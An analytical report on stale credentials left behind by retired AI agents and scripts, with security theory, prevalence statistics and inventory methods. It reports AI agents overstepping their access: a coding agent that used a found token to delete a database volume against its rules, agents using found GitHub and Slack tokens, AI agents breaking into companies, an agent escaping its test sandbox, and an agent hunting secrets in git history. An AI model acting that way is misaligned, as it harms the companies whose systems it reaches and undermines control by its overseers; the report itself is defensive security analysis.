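Suppose the manufacturer does this for an agent that answers suppliers' questions about delivery dates. The old tool server is still running, with its token for the supplier database, so the new agent's list of tools includes "update supplier record". If a supplier writes to say it has changed banks, the agent may change the bank details, although the company only meant it to answer questions.

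A script built from the same file would do no harm with the leftover entry because it calls only the functions named in its code, whereas an agent chooses from the whole list of tools. The agent also has little chance of noticing that one tool is a leftover, since the tool has a name and description like the others and the token stays on the server. Better judgement about obstacles would not help in this case, because the agent is not working around one.

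GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages and verified that 2,117 of them were valid. It partly blames quick-start guides that tell developers to paste credentials into these files.

Agents also create such files themselves. Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. The credential and the permission to use it both stay in the file after the task is over, so the agent can run the same command in a later session without asking. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files.

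Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files, and handoff notes. Handoff notes let a later session continue the work, so the next agent is likely to read them. A credential can then pass from one agent to another without anyone copying a configuration.

An agent can use another agent's credential without holding it. Help Net Security reports that some of the agents Arrakis examined could hand a task to a second agent that ran under its own credentials. The first agent gets the result without being granted any permission itself. If the company meant to retire the second agent, a current agent can still act through that agent's stale credentials by sending it a request.

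These findings establish that credentials are available to agents in this way, but not that the credentials are stale.

### An outsider's agent finds the credential

Someone outside the company can use a stale credential only if they can get a copy of it, for example from public code. Attackers have long searched for such copies with scanners, which are scripts that look for strings in known formats, such as the prefix a provider gives its keys. A scanner can easily miss a password that is an ordinary word, and somebody still has to work out what each result gives access to. An agent can read the surrounding code to find out which service a password belongs to, and then try it.

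Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes a GitGuardian test of how an AI agent searches for credentials. GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, placing them in configuration files, side branches (parallel versions of the code) and the commit history (the record of past changes). They then ran an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out simulated attacks. This version of ARTEX had no dedicated secret scanner. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

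In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine planted credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. It searched old versions of the files with git and grep, two common programming tools. One of the credentials it recovered was an Amazon cloud key that the researchers had added in one change and removed in the next. An agent can therefore still find a key that a developer deleted from the code when a project ended.

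The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measures discovery only. Help Net Security's account omits the model's name, the number of runs, how many runs ended without an investigation, and why the agent missed the ninth credential. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection against leaked secrets, and a repository containing nine secrets is an easy place to find some. The result is still plausible, because searching old versions of files is routine for a coding agent.

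Agents sometimes use the credentials they discover, as three incidents show. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* reports that Google's Gemini got into three real companies during a security test in May 2026, in two cases with a working credential from public code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where a shared credential gave an intruding agent administrator access, according to SC Media's *Think of identity dark matter as a containment challenge*. Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 that attackers had used ARTEX agents to enter companies' cloud systems with leaked credentials, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

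### Grading the cases

The table grades each case on the three conditions. "Not reported" means that the sources named here do not settle the point.

| Case | Had the purpose ended? | Was the credential valid? | Did an AI agent act with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Not reported | Yes | Yes, it deleted a volume |
| Opus 4.6, GitHub token | Not reported | Yes | Yes, for a pull request |
| Opus 4.6, Slack token | Not reported | Yes | Yes, it posted a message |
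| NordLayer's coding assistant | Not reported | Not reported | It exposed the extra credentials, with no reported login |
| GitGuardian's test | Does not apply, as researchers planted the credentials | Not reported | No, the model declined |
| Gemini test | Not reported | Yes, in two of three break-ins | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's ARTEX disclosure | Not reported | Yes | Yes, for attackers |
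| Context.ai and Vercel | Unclear, because the order of events is unknown | Yes | None reported |

None of these is a confirmed case of an agent acting through a stale credential. The missing evidence is nearly always whether anybody still needed the credential before the incident, probably because investigators can contain the incident without knowing. They have to find out which credential the agent used and what it allowed, and then they can revoke it. Proving that the credential was stale would take a dated record of the decision to retire the service and a later dated record of the agent's request.

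Cases without an attacker may also be less likely to become public. If a retired agent keeps approving invoices, the company may never notice, and if it does, it may have no duty to tell anyone. Both Opus 4.6 incidents are known because Anthropic chose to publish them.

An agent can get into a system without anyone intending it. Help Net Security reported that WorkOS, which sells tools to software developers, confirmed in November 2026 that a researcher's agent had escaped its test environment and entered one of the company's internal applications. The researcher was running a security benchmark and had not meant to involve WorkOS. The report describes unauthorised requests to the application but does not identify a stale credential behind them.

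The account that sounds closest to an agent using a stale credential with no attacker involved comes from a survey by 1Password, which sells password and secrets management. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes an anonymous network administrator who blames a major outage on the fact that "an AI agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew about it". Finding the cause took a long time because the administrator's company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

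Help Net Security describes the outage as a case of an agent that kept using a credential after it had expired. But services normally refuse expired credentials, and a refusal would explain the outage, because anything that depended on the agent's work would fail once the agent lost access. On that reading, the credential stopped working while the agent was still needed, which is the opposite of staleness.

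## Why is this a different failure from a bad agent policy?

A bad agent policy permits an action that nobody wants the agent to take. A stale identity leaves the agent able to take an action that people once wanted but no longer do, regardless of what the policy permits. Either can lead to the same unwanted payment, but the fix for a bad policy is to rewrite it, while the fix for a stale identity is to revoke its credential.

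### Three sets of actions

Take an action to be one complete request, in which a particular agent asks a particular service to do something with a particular credential. At any time *t*, three sets of actions matter:

- **P** contains the actions that the agent's policy permits.
- **A** contains the actions that relying services would carry out on the credentials the agent can reach.
- **J** contains the actions that a current purpose justifies.

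On 28 February, the invoice agent's approval of a matching invoice with its finance key was in all three sets. On 1 March, the company gave this work to the accounting firm, so the action dropped out of J. It stayed in A because the finance system still accepts the key, and it stayed in P unless somebody changed the agent's rules. An action has to include who makes the request, because the company still wants somebody to approve invoices, but no longer this agent.

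A policy failure is an action in P but outside J. A stale-identity failure is an action in A that is outside J because the credential's purpose has ended. One action can be both, for example when a scheduler restarts the invoice agent under its old rules.

The actions an agent can take depend on how the company enforces the policy. If every request goes through a policy check, the agent can take only actions in both P and A, written P ∩ A. If some requests can reach a service without the check, only A limits what the agent can do.

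Instructions in a prompt are not such a check. Surapani and colleagues argue that enforcement needs a control outside the model that can block a request before it takes effect. They accept that training models to respect instructions makes them propose unauthorised actions less often, but it doesn't rule those actions out. A written instruction makes some actions in A less likely without removing any of them.

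Retiring an agent can even increase what its credentials allow. Suppose the invoice agent's requests went through a gateway that blocked approvals above €10,000. When the team switches the agent off, it also deletes the gateway's rules for it because they seem to be no longer needed. The finance key never had a limit of its own, so any program that now finds the key and contacts the finance system directly can approve an invoice of any size.

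J is the hardest of the three sets to write down. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a smaller version of the same problem, within a single coding task. An agent may need to edit a second file for one step, and it often keeps access to that file after the step is finished. The paper also uses J, for an ideal relation between an action and the task that justifies it. Its program, PORTICO, withdraws such access when the step ends, but it can enforce only an approximation of J that it compiles from a written contract. A poor contract will therefore grant too much or too little access.

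Nobody can work out J from a list of current permissions either. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compare two organisations whose current permissions look identical. Both have authorised agent 1, which has authorised agent 2 to export data. One has also authorised agent 2 directly. If each organisation withdraws agent 1's grant, agent 2 should keep its access only where it has the direct grant.

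Choi and colleagues prove that with N agents, one pattern of access can be consistent with at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories that would require different decisions later. For ten agents, that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion. Their model covers only who granted what to whom. To know J, a company would also need to know why each grant was made.

### Which repair stops which harm

Suppose the manufacturer also runs a support agent that answers suppliers' questions about deliveries. The agent reads the delivery database and sends email through a gateway, which checks each request against the agent's policy. The gateway also holds the credentials for both systems, so the agent cannot use them any other way. But the agent can run commands on its own machine, and requests it sends from there bypass the gateway.

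In April a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. While looking into the complaint, the support agent finds the retired invoice agent's finance key in an old configuration file.

The agent could now approve the invoice with the old key, although the accounting firm is already handling it, and the company might pay twice. It could also explain a late shipment by emailing one supplier's delivery schedule to a competing supplier. This leak would involve only current credentials, because the agent's work requires it to read every supplier's deliveries and to email every supplier.

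A faulty policy lets the agent do whatever would resolve a complaint, when it should only let the agent tell suppliers about their own deliveries.

| | Finance key still live | Finance key revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Sound policy | The agent can approve the invoice by contacting the finance system directly. The gateway blocks the leak. | Neither harm can happen. |
| Faulty policy | Both harms can happen. | The finance system refuses the key. The agent can still leak the schedule. |

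Revoking the key stops the payment under either policy, and repairing the policy stops the leak whether or not the key is live. If the policy is sound but the key is still live, the payment can still go through, and rewriting the policy would not help.

This depends on the gap in the gateway's coverage. If every request from the support agent went through the gateway's check, a sound policy would block the payment as well. The company would still have a reason to revoke the key, because the gateway covers only the support agent. A developer's coding assistant that opened the same configuration file could use the key without going through the gateway.

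To stop the leak through revocation, the company would have to revoke the support agent's own access to email or the delivery database, which would also stop the agent's legitimate work. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security vendor Token Security, gives a similar example in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. Someone messages a support desk to request a password reset on an administrator's account. One agent extracts the account number and passes it to a second agent, which can reset anybody's password. Neither agent checks whether the sender is entitled to make the request. The example is hypothetical. Every credential in it is in daily use, so a company with no stale identities would be just as exposed.

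Removing stale identities also does little against theft of credentials in use. The Cloud Security Alliance article cites the 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner, in which attackers stole credentials from running build jobs and reused them within minutes.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Security researchers have long known that a correct program can do harm through the access it has. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he calls "a nearly true story". The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

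Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for debugging output. Staff also gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence.

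Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. He considers adding rules to the compiler and finds none that work. Banning writes to other directories would break legitimate uses, and banning the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare's rules for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". A company would have the same difficulty writing an agent policy that forbids every unwanted use of every leftover credential.

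Hardy also asks when the compiler went wrong, since its code was originally correct. He answers that it became wrong when staff added the licence. That change expanded A to include actions outside J. An identity instead becomes stale when J changes, even if the program and its access stay the same. If Tymshare had stopped collecting statistics but left the licence in place, the compiler could still have overwritten the billing file, using a licence that no longer had a purpose.

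Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file and would receive another from the user for the debugging output, so a user who knew only the billing file's name could not make the compiler write there. Capabilities can still go stale, because the compiler would keep its capability for the statistics file until somebody withdrew it, but that leftover capability could damage only that file.

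Surapani and colleagues apply the confused deputy problem to AI agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a hidden request for a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent with a valid credential. That failure requires somebody to plant the request, and it can happen even when every credential is current. A stale-identity failure can happen without any deception, for example when a scheduler restarts the invoice agent.

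### Miller's permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority, two ideas that access lists tend to merge. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through other programs.

In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it but still lacks permission. His authority depends on both the system's permissions and Alice's behavior.

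An agent that uses a tool server is in Bob's position. The supplier database has no record of the agent, only of the tool server, so an auditor who lists the agent's permissions there will find none. The agent can still change a supplier's bank details if the tool server forwards its requests.

The distinction also explains why enforcement matters. Miller and Shapiro point out that a limit calculated from permissions alone can overstate authority, because intermediate programs may pass on less than they could. If the tool server forwards only lookups, the agent cannot change anything through it, even though the server's token would allow changes. A gateway that checks every request reduces the agent's authority from A to P ∩ A in the same way.

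*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) credits the informal definitions of permission and authority to Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), and proposes formal ones. Both concepts concern what a program can do, regardless of whether anybody still wants it done, so this analysis also needs J.

### "A good policy would forbid using found credentials"

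The deletion of PocketOS's database seems to support this objection. A rule against using credentials not supplied for the task would have covered the token the coding agent found, so the incident looks like a policy failure.

Such a rule is worth having, and a gateway that enforced it on every request would have stopped the deletion. But the PocketOS agent apparently already had relevant rules and, by its own later explanation, which may not be reliable, broke them. If so, the deletion was outside P. It happened because it was in A and nothing checked the request against P, so the agent could have broken a better-worded instruction too.

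PocketOS had also misjudged A. Its founder, Crane, had assumed that the token's purpose limited what it could do. heise online quotes him as writing that the company would never have stored the token if it had known that a token made for managing domains could delete volumes. The incident shows how far A can exceed both P and J, but it is not evidence about staleness, since PocketOS may still have needed the token.

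A rule about found credentials also does not cover credentials that an agent inherits. An agent that starts with a copied configuration breaks no rule by using the credentials in it. The company could tell the agent to use only credentials that are still authorised, but the agent may have no way to know which those are.

In a similar test, Choi and colleagues gave four AI models short summaries of who had granted and withdrawn access in 16 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With the summaries alone, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of the 16 pairs. When a trusted source also supplied the current decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The models probably failed more from lack of information than from poor reasoning, and an agent that finds an old key in a file usually has even less information.

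Apelblat proposes a stronger policy, under which the company would specify which systems an agent may access and what it may do there, and would block everything else while the agent runs. This would keep the support agent out of the finance system even if nobody had revoked the key, provided every request went through the check. It would not restrain an outsider's agent, which runs under somebody else's policy or none.

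Many incidents probably have both causes. A missing or unenforced rule lets the agent make the request, and a leftover credential lets it succeed. If every request goes through the policy check, either fixing the rule or revoking the credential is enough to prevent that particular harm.

### "This is only excess privilege"

Security engineers already have the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access it needs. The invoice agent needs no access after 1 March, so any access its credentials still allow is excessive. If the principle applies at every moment, it covers stale identities too, and to that extent the objection is correct.

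In practice, though, engineers usually apply it by comparing an identity's permissions with its job. On 28 February the finance key would have passed that comparison, because it let the agent look up purchase orders and approve invoices, which was the agent's job. A day or two later the key was stale, with the same permissions. Narrowing them would not have helped, because by then the key should have had none.

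OWASP also lists improper offboarding and excess privilege as separate risks, and Okta, which sells identity software, detects them differently. It finds improper offboarding by looking for accounts that are unused or have no owner, and excess privilege by comparing an identity's permissions with the ones it uses. Neither method would flag an account that uses all its permissions for work nobody needs any more.

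The Cloud Security Alliance article, written by a practitioner at the identity company Saviynt, argues that least privilege alone is no longer enough. It proposes that companies should be able to answer several questions about every non-human identity, beginning with "Why does it exist right now?" That question is about J, and a list of permissions does not answer it. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) makes the related design point that a security team working separately from a system's users does not know how much authority is enough, because that becomes clear only when somebody makes a request.

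Staleness and excessive permissions often occur together, and each makes the other worse. If PocketOS had stopped using the token to manage its domains, the token would have been stale as well as far too powerful. Either revoking it or limiting it to domains would then have prevented the deletion, although an agent could still have used a domain token left in a file to take the company's websites offline.

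### "This is ordinary security housekeeping"

Most of this objection is right. Credentials outlived programs long before AI agents existed, for the same reasons they do now, and the fix is still to revoke them. A company that reliably removed the accounts of its retired scripts could use much the same procedure for its agents. A stale key is also dangerous without any AI, because a human intruder can use it.

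Agents do change how a leftover credential gets used, because an agent may try any action in A, not only those written into its code. Access that did no harm for years can therefore become dangerous when a company replaces a script with an agent, even though nobody has issued a new credential.

An agent's authority can also grow without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments because somebody added a tool. They recommend a fresh approval whenever this happens. A conventional script can't use new access until a programmer writes code for it, which gives the company at least one occasion to ask whether the script should have that access.

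An agent's purposes may also end more often. A payroll script has the same purpose for years, whereas an agent may take on a new task every few minutes and need different access for each. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a coding agent needs a second file only until a test passes, perhaps a few minutes later. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can still be valid after the task is complete, and that a request acceptable as the first step of a task may not be acceptable as the fiftieth. Quarterly account reviews are too infrequent to catch unneeded access on the day it stops being needed.

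Apelblat, whose company sells products for this problem, adds an organisational difference. Business users often create agents themselves, outside the usual access reviews, and the credentials sit in the settings of what looks like a chat assistant. The same thing happened earlier with spreadsheets and office automation, so the difference is probably one of degree.

These arguments are based on how agents work and how people set them up. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agents and authorisation, but did not measure whether leftover credentials cause more harm in companies that run agents than in companies that run only scripts.

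## How many stale identities are there?

There seems to be no published count of stale identities. Several large studies test whether leaked credentials still work, and others count agents and accounts that nobody uses. None of them establishes that the purpose of a credential, agent or account has ended.

### Leaked credentials that still work

GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for credentials and, where it can, checks whether they work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A year earlier, nearly 70% of the same set had worked.

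This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey because GitGuardian tested the credentials. But GitGuardian does not say how many credentials were in the set, and it could retest only those it can check automatically. It counts 1.3 million secrets that it cannot check. One of the report's headings also describes the figure as 64% of "secrets leaked in 2022", when it is 64% of those that worked in 2022. The difference can be large, since GitGuardian could confirm only a small share of the secrets in MCP configuration files as valid.

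A leaked credential is not necessarily stale. GitGuardian explains the 64% by saying that teams leave these credentials alone because replacing them could break the programs that rely on them, which suggests that many are still needed. Stale credentials inside a company might last longer than leaked ones, because GitGuardian automatically emails the author when it finds a secret in newly published code, but nobody may ever warn the owner of a forgotten key in a private configuration file.

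### A half-life for leaked credentials

Suppose owners remove the same fraction *r* of the surviving credentials every year. If 64% survive four years, then (1 − *r*)⁴ = 0.64, so *r* is about 0.106, or 11% a year. Half of the credentials would be gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.894 ≈ 6.2 years.

The four-year figure is approximate, because a credential found in December 2022 was only about three years old in January 2026. If the average age were three and a half years, the half-life would be 5.4 years.

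The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. GitGuardian also gives the share still valid among credentials it found in later years, which makes a rough test possible:

| Year found | Years elapsed, at most | Still valid at a constant rate | Still valid, according to GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 89% | 77% |
| 2024 | 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 2023 | 3 | 72% | 66% |
| 2022 | 4 | 64% | 64% |

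Owners had already removed 23% of the 2025 credentials, about twice what the constant rate predicts, even though many had been public for only a few months. Removal then slows, and the 2022 and 2023 sets differ by two percentage points. Some of this pattern may reflect changes in what people leak, because each row covers different credentials. But the 2022 set also shows a milder slowdown when followed over time, losing about 11% a year up to January 2025 and about 9% in the following year.

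This is probably because some owners revoke a credential soon after learning of the leak, and most of the others never do. If so, 6.2 years is too short. If the 2022 set keeps losing 9% of its remaining credentials a year, half of the set will be gone about 7 years after the leak. At 3% a year, the rate suggested by comparing the 2023 and 2022 sets, that would take about 12 years.

### An academic study of keys on websites

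*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable measurement from three universities, which had no security product to sell. The researchers searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites, using records of everything a browser loads when it opens them. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including Amazon's cloud, the payment company Stripe and OpenAI. The keys had been publicly visible for 12 months on average.

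The researchers then emailed the organisations responsible and kept testing the keys. Of the 1,175 keys that worked on the day of the first emails, 865 still worked two weeks later and 660 (56%) still worked after 172 days, although the emails reached only 71% of the affected sites.

Organisations were quicker to take keys off their web pages, and the number of visible keys halved within two weeks, but removing a key from a page does not revoke it.

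Demir and colleagues suggest several reasons why owners removed keys without revoking them. Some owners may have thought removal was enough, and others may have used the same key elsewhere, which would make it hard to replace. Some keys may no longer have been in use. Those would be the stale ones, but the researchers do not estimate how many there were.

### Agents and accounts that nobody uses

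Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* gives one of the few figures for AI agents from actual systems. It reports that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" in Token's customers' systems had never been used, though their access remained active. These are assistants, such as custom GPTs and Microsoft Copilot agents, that employees have connected to company systems or data. Token does not say how many chatbots or customers the figure covers, or when it did the research.

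The 65.4% figure may include chatbots that are too new to have been used, such as one built yesterday for a product launch next week. These are not stale, but their number is unknown without the chatbots' ages. The figure also omits chatbots that people used for months and then abandoned, which are probably a more typical kind of stale agent. The share of chatbots that are stale could therefore be higher or lower than 65.4%.

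The claim has also become stronger in retelling. Token's report refers to active "access", some of which may be uploaded files rather than credentials, but Help Net Security described it as live credentials when it interviewed Token's chief executive, Apelblat. He replied that the same pattern had left service accounts and API keys with privileges that "outlive their legitimate purpose". The 65.4% figure and Arrakis's figure for agents that had not run in 60 days both measure use, not whether a legitimate purpose remains.

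Figures for accounts in general are even harder to apply to software. Veza (2025), which sells tools for managing access, analysed its customers' data and reported that 38% of all accounts were dormant and 8%, or 824,000, were orphaned. That implies about 10 million accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*, Veza also found 78,000 former employees with active credentials, who made up 3% of all users. That implies 2.6 million users. Veza (2025) reports 17 machine identities for every human user, which would mean about 44 million machine identities. If these figures describe the same customers, the 10 million accounts cannot include most of the machine identities, so the 38% does not cover them.

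### What people report in surveys

Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of American companies with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers. In *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, Atwell (2026) reports that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when a task is finished.

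The 40% is a share of about 500 developers, not of agents or credentials. A developer who gave one agent persistent access counts the same as one who gave it to fifty. Persistent access is also not necessarily stale, because the agent may need it again the next morning.

In answer to a more relevant question, 34% of all respondents said their company had experienced non-human credentials that were "not rotated or left active longer than intended". This covers both keys that are overdue for replacement, which may still be in daily use, and keys left active after a project has ended, which are stale. One such key in a company of 10,000 people would also be enough for a yes. Slightly more respondents, 38%, reported disruptions caused by credential problems such as expiry or revocation, which helps explain why engineers hesitate to remove a key they do not recognise.

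Respondents often cannot know the answers. In the same survey, a third of the IT and security staff said they had no idea how many non-human identities or agents their company used. Answers also vary with seniority. CIO Influence reports figures from ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, showing that 80% of top leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant or orphaned machine accounts, but barely half of the practitioners confirmed it.

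In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. This indicates a risk of leftover identities but doesn't measure how many there are. A small team may remove every credential without a written process, and a company with a process may not follow it.

### Machine identities per person

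Published ratios of machine identities to people range from 1:3 to nearly 500:1 in some sectors. BetaNews' *43 percent of cloud identities are abandoned and unused* (2021) cites figures from the security company Varonis in which one in four cloud identities was non-human, or one for every three people. Veza's ratio is 17:1, and SecureW2's *The Non-Human Identity Crisis* gives 45:1. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109:1. Entro Security's figure rose from 92:1 to 144:1 in a year, according to SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* reports research by Obsidian Security in which some sectors approach 500:1.

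These companies count different things. The manufacturer's invoice-matching agent is one identity if a company counts agents and five if it counts credentials. If the company also counts the access tokens that the agent obtains every hour, the number grows each day. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* mentions service accounts, bots and machine credentials. AlgeriaTech's *The Credential Explosion No One Planned For* describes a 2025 CyberArk survey that also counted certificates, OAuth tokens and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. The article's examples work out to 82 non-human identities for each human one.

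Veza reports a much lower ratio than CyberArk even though its list is as broad, so definitions do not explain the whole spread. The methods also differ, as Veza analysed its customers' records, while Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,930 security leaders, some of whom may have been estimating.

The number of people is also less certain than it looks. Sysdig (2025), a cloud security company, announced that there were 40,000 times more machine identities than human ones. Yet Quinn's *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1* gives the averages from Sysdig's report as 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, which is about 45 to 1. The difference between the averages is 40,690, so somebody may have turned "40,000 more" into "40,000 times more". The headline may instead describe an extreme case, since the summary of Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report*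 (2025) says "up to 40,000x". Nearly 15% of the organisations had no connected user accounts, probably because their staff logged in through a separate service. Counting only the accounts Sysdig could see would greatly inflate the ratio for companies with a similar arrangement.

None of these ratios measures staleness. A company with 144 machine identities per employee might have fewer stale ones than a company with three per employee.

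### Figures from companies that sell the remedy

Nearly all of these figures, except those from Demir and colleagues, come from companies that sell protection against the problem, but they could still be accurate. GitGuardian's result depends on whether services accept the credentials, and the university study also found that many exposed keys keep working for months after a warning.

Commercial interest probably has more influence on which questions companies ask and how they describe the answers. Token Security paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write its questions. 1Password published its survey on 28 July. A day later, *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) cited the 40% figure when describing the company's new product, which removes standing access.

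Scans of customers' systems also don't cover a random sample of companies. Customers may have bought the product because they had a serious problem, or because they take more care than other companies. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

A company with good access to its customers' data may still not produce a useful count of stale identities. GitGuardian checked its customers' secrets against policies derived from OWASP's list of risks and found that 60.4% of the policy violations involved secrets that had not been replaced for too long. But its published breakdown has no category for improper offboarding, which OWASP ranks as the top risk.

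### How leftovers accumulate

A company that removes nearly all of its old credentials can still have hundreds of stale ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that it retires 40 agents a month, each with five credentials, and misses 10% of the credentials. If each missed credential works for an average of 30 months before somebody finds it or it expires, the company will eventually have about 600 stale credentials that still work.

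Each month the company should retire 200 credentials but misses 20 of them. If missed credentials last 30 months on average, the number of stale credentials eventually settles at 20 × 30 = 600. If every one lasts exactly 30 months, the company reaches 600 after two and a half years.

Halving either the share of credentials missed or the time a missed credential lasts would reduce the total to 300. If the company instead removes all 600 stale credentials once, in January, and changes nothing else, it will have 240 again a year later.

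The total depends heavily on how long the leftovers last. If they disappeared at the constant 11% a year calculated above for leaked credentials, they would last about nine years on average. The company would have about 920 after five years, and the total would eventually approach 2,150.

### The missing measurement

No published figure corresponds to the 10% in this example. To produce one, a researcher would need to measure the share of retired agents that still have working credentials.

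SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) comes closest to a count. It reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm EMA for Cequence, a security vendor. Thirty percent of AI agent pilots had been abandoned, formally discontinued or paused indefinitely. According to SecureWorld, "most of these" were real deployments with credentials that nobody cleaned up. It doesn't give a number for "most" or indicate that anyone tested the credentials. Some of the paused pilots may also resume.

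Help Net Security reports a rough equivalent for people: Veza found that 38% of the identities marked inactive in personnel systems still had live permissions in business applications. This is the right kind of measurement because it starts from a record that somebody has left and then checks what still works. However, Veza's own announcement gives 38% as the share of all accounts that are dormant, so one of the two claims may be a misreading of the other.

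When a company decides to retire an agent, it could record the date and all of the agent's credentials, then test those credentials a day, a month and three months later, leaving out any that another program still needs. It should report the share of credentials that still work separately from the share of retired agents with at least one working credential, because the two can differ widely. If a company misses 10% of credentials at random and each agent has five, about 41% of its retired agents (1 − 0.9⁵) still have some access. If it misses 10% of credentials because it forgot some agents entirely, only 10% of its retired agents still have access.

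Most companies could not run this test today, because they have no dated list of retired agents. In EMA's survey, 47% could not reliably list even the agents they had deployed. Companies that keep such records are probably better than average at removing credentials, so the first published figure may well be too low.

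## How can a stale identity be told from one still needed?

A log can show when a program last used an identity, but not whether anyone still needs the work done. To find out, a company has to compare what the identity does with a record of its purpose. Few companies have that record, so most start with the logs. Cloud providers' tools for finding unused accounts do the same. Both methods require the company to have a list of its identities first.

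### Building the inventory

No single system lists every non-human identity, because each issuer records only the credentials it created. An inventory has to combine several sources.

| Source | What it lists | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider (the system that manages a company's logins) | Accounts and applications registered with it | Keys and database logins that other services issued |
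| Cloud permission records and logs | Service accounts, roles, keys and their recent use | Anything outside that cloud, and some kinds of use inside it |
| Secret stores | Credentials that developers chose to put there | Credentials kept anywhere else |
| Build-pipeline settings | Secrets that automated jobs can use | Copies elsewhere, and whether the issuer still accepts the secret |
| Lists of OAuth grants | Applications that people have let into their accounts at one provider | Grants at other providers, and whether the application still exists |
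| Tool-server configurations | Connections between agents and tools, often with credentials | Servers on employees' own laptops, and tokens that a server stores in its own database |
| Code scans | Credentials in recognisable formats | Files outside the scan, and passwords that look like ordinary words |

Commercial products combine some of these lists. Okta's *Non-human identities* describes one that continuously collects data from the applications and identity providers a company connects to it, and labels the service accounts, keys and AI agents it finds. It collects nothing from unconnected applications, so it may miss agents that employees set up themselves. Surapani and colleagues call an unregistered agent a shadow agent, and point out that the services it uses may receive only a generic key that nobody can trace to it. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300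 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access.

Secret stores are incomplete because people also keep credentials elsewhere. Atwell reports that in 1Password's survey, 60% of respondents kept credentials in a dedicated secrets manager, but 30% kept some in environment files, 25% wrote some directly into code or configuration files, and 23% sent some to colleagues through Slack, email or similar tools. The average respondent used 2.8 methods, so a credential in the store may also have copies outside it.

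The invoice-matching agent's five credentials would turn up in different places. The cloud provider's records include the service account and its key, and the mail provider's list of grants includes the employee's consent. The deployment token is in the pipeline's settings, and the supplier database token is in the tool server's configuration. The finance system's API key is in none of these places, but a code scan might find it in the agent's configuration if the scan covers that file. Otherwise the key appears only in the finance system's own list of keys. That key can approve payments, so an inventory should include the key lists of the most important relying services, even if an administrator has to copy them by hand.

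Someone then has to work out which entries belong together. Google Cloud's *View recent usage for service accounts and keys* explains that a Google key file contains the key's unique ID. An administrator who finds the file on an old machine can use that ID to match it to an account. An API key that is just a string may not include anything that identifies its account.

Surapani and colleagues recommend an inventory that records, in addition to credentials, which tools each agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which other agents it can create, and who is accountable for it. They warn that burdensome registration drives people to create agents outside the system, so registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration.

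### Time since last use

The usual sign of a stale identity is that no program has used it for some time. The three largest cloud providers all offer tools that check for this, typically with a threshold of 90 days.

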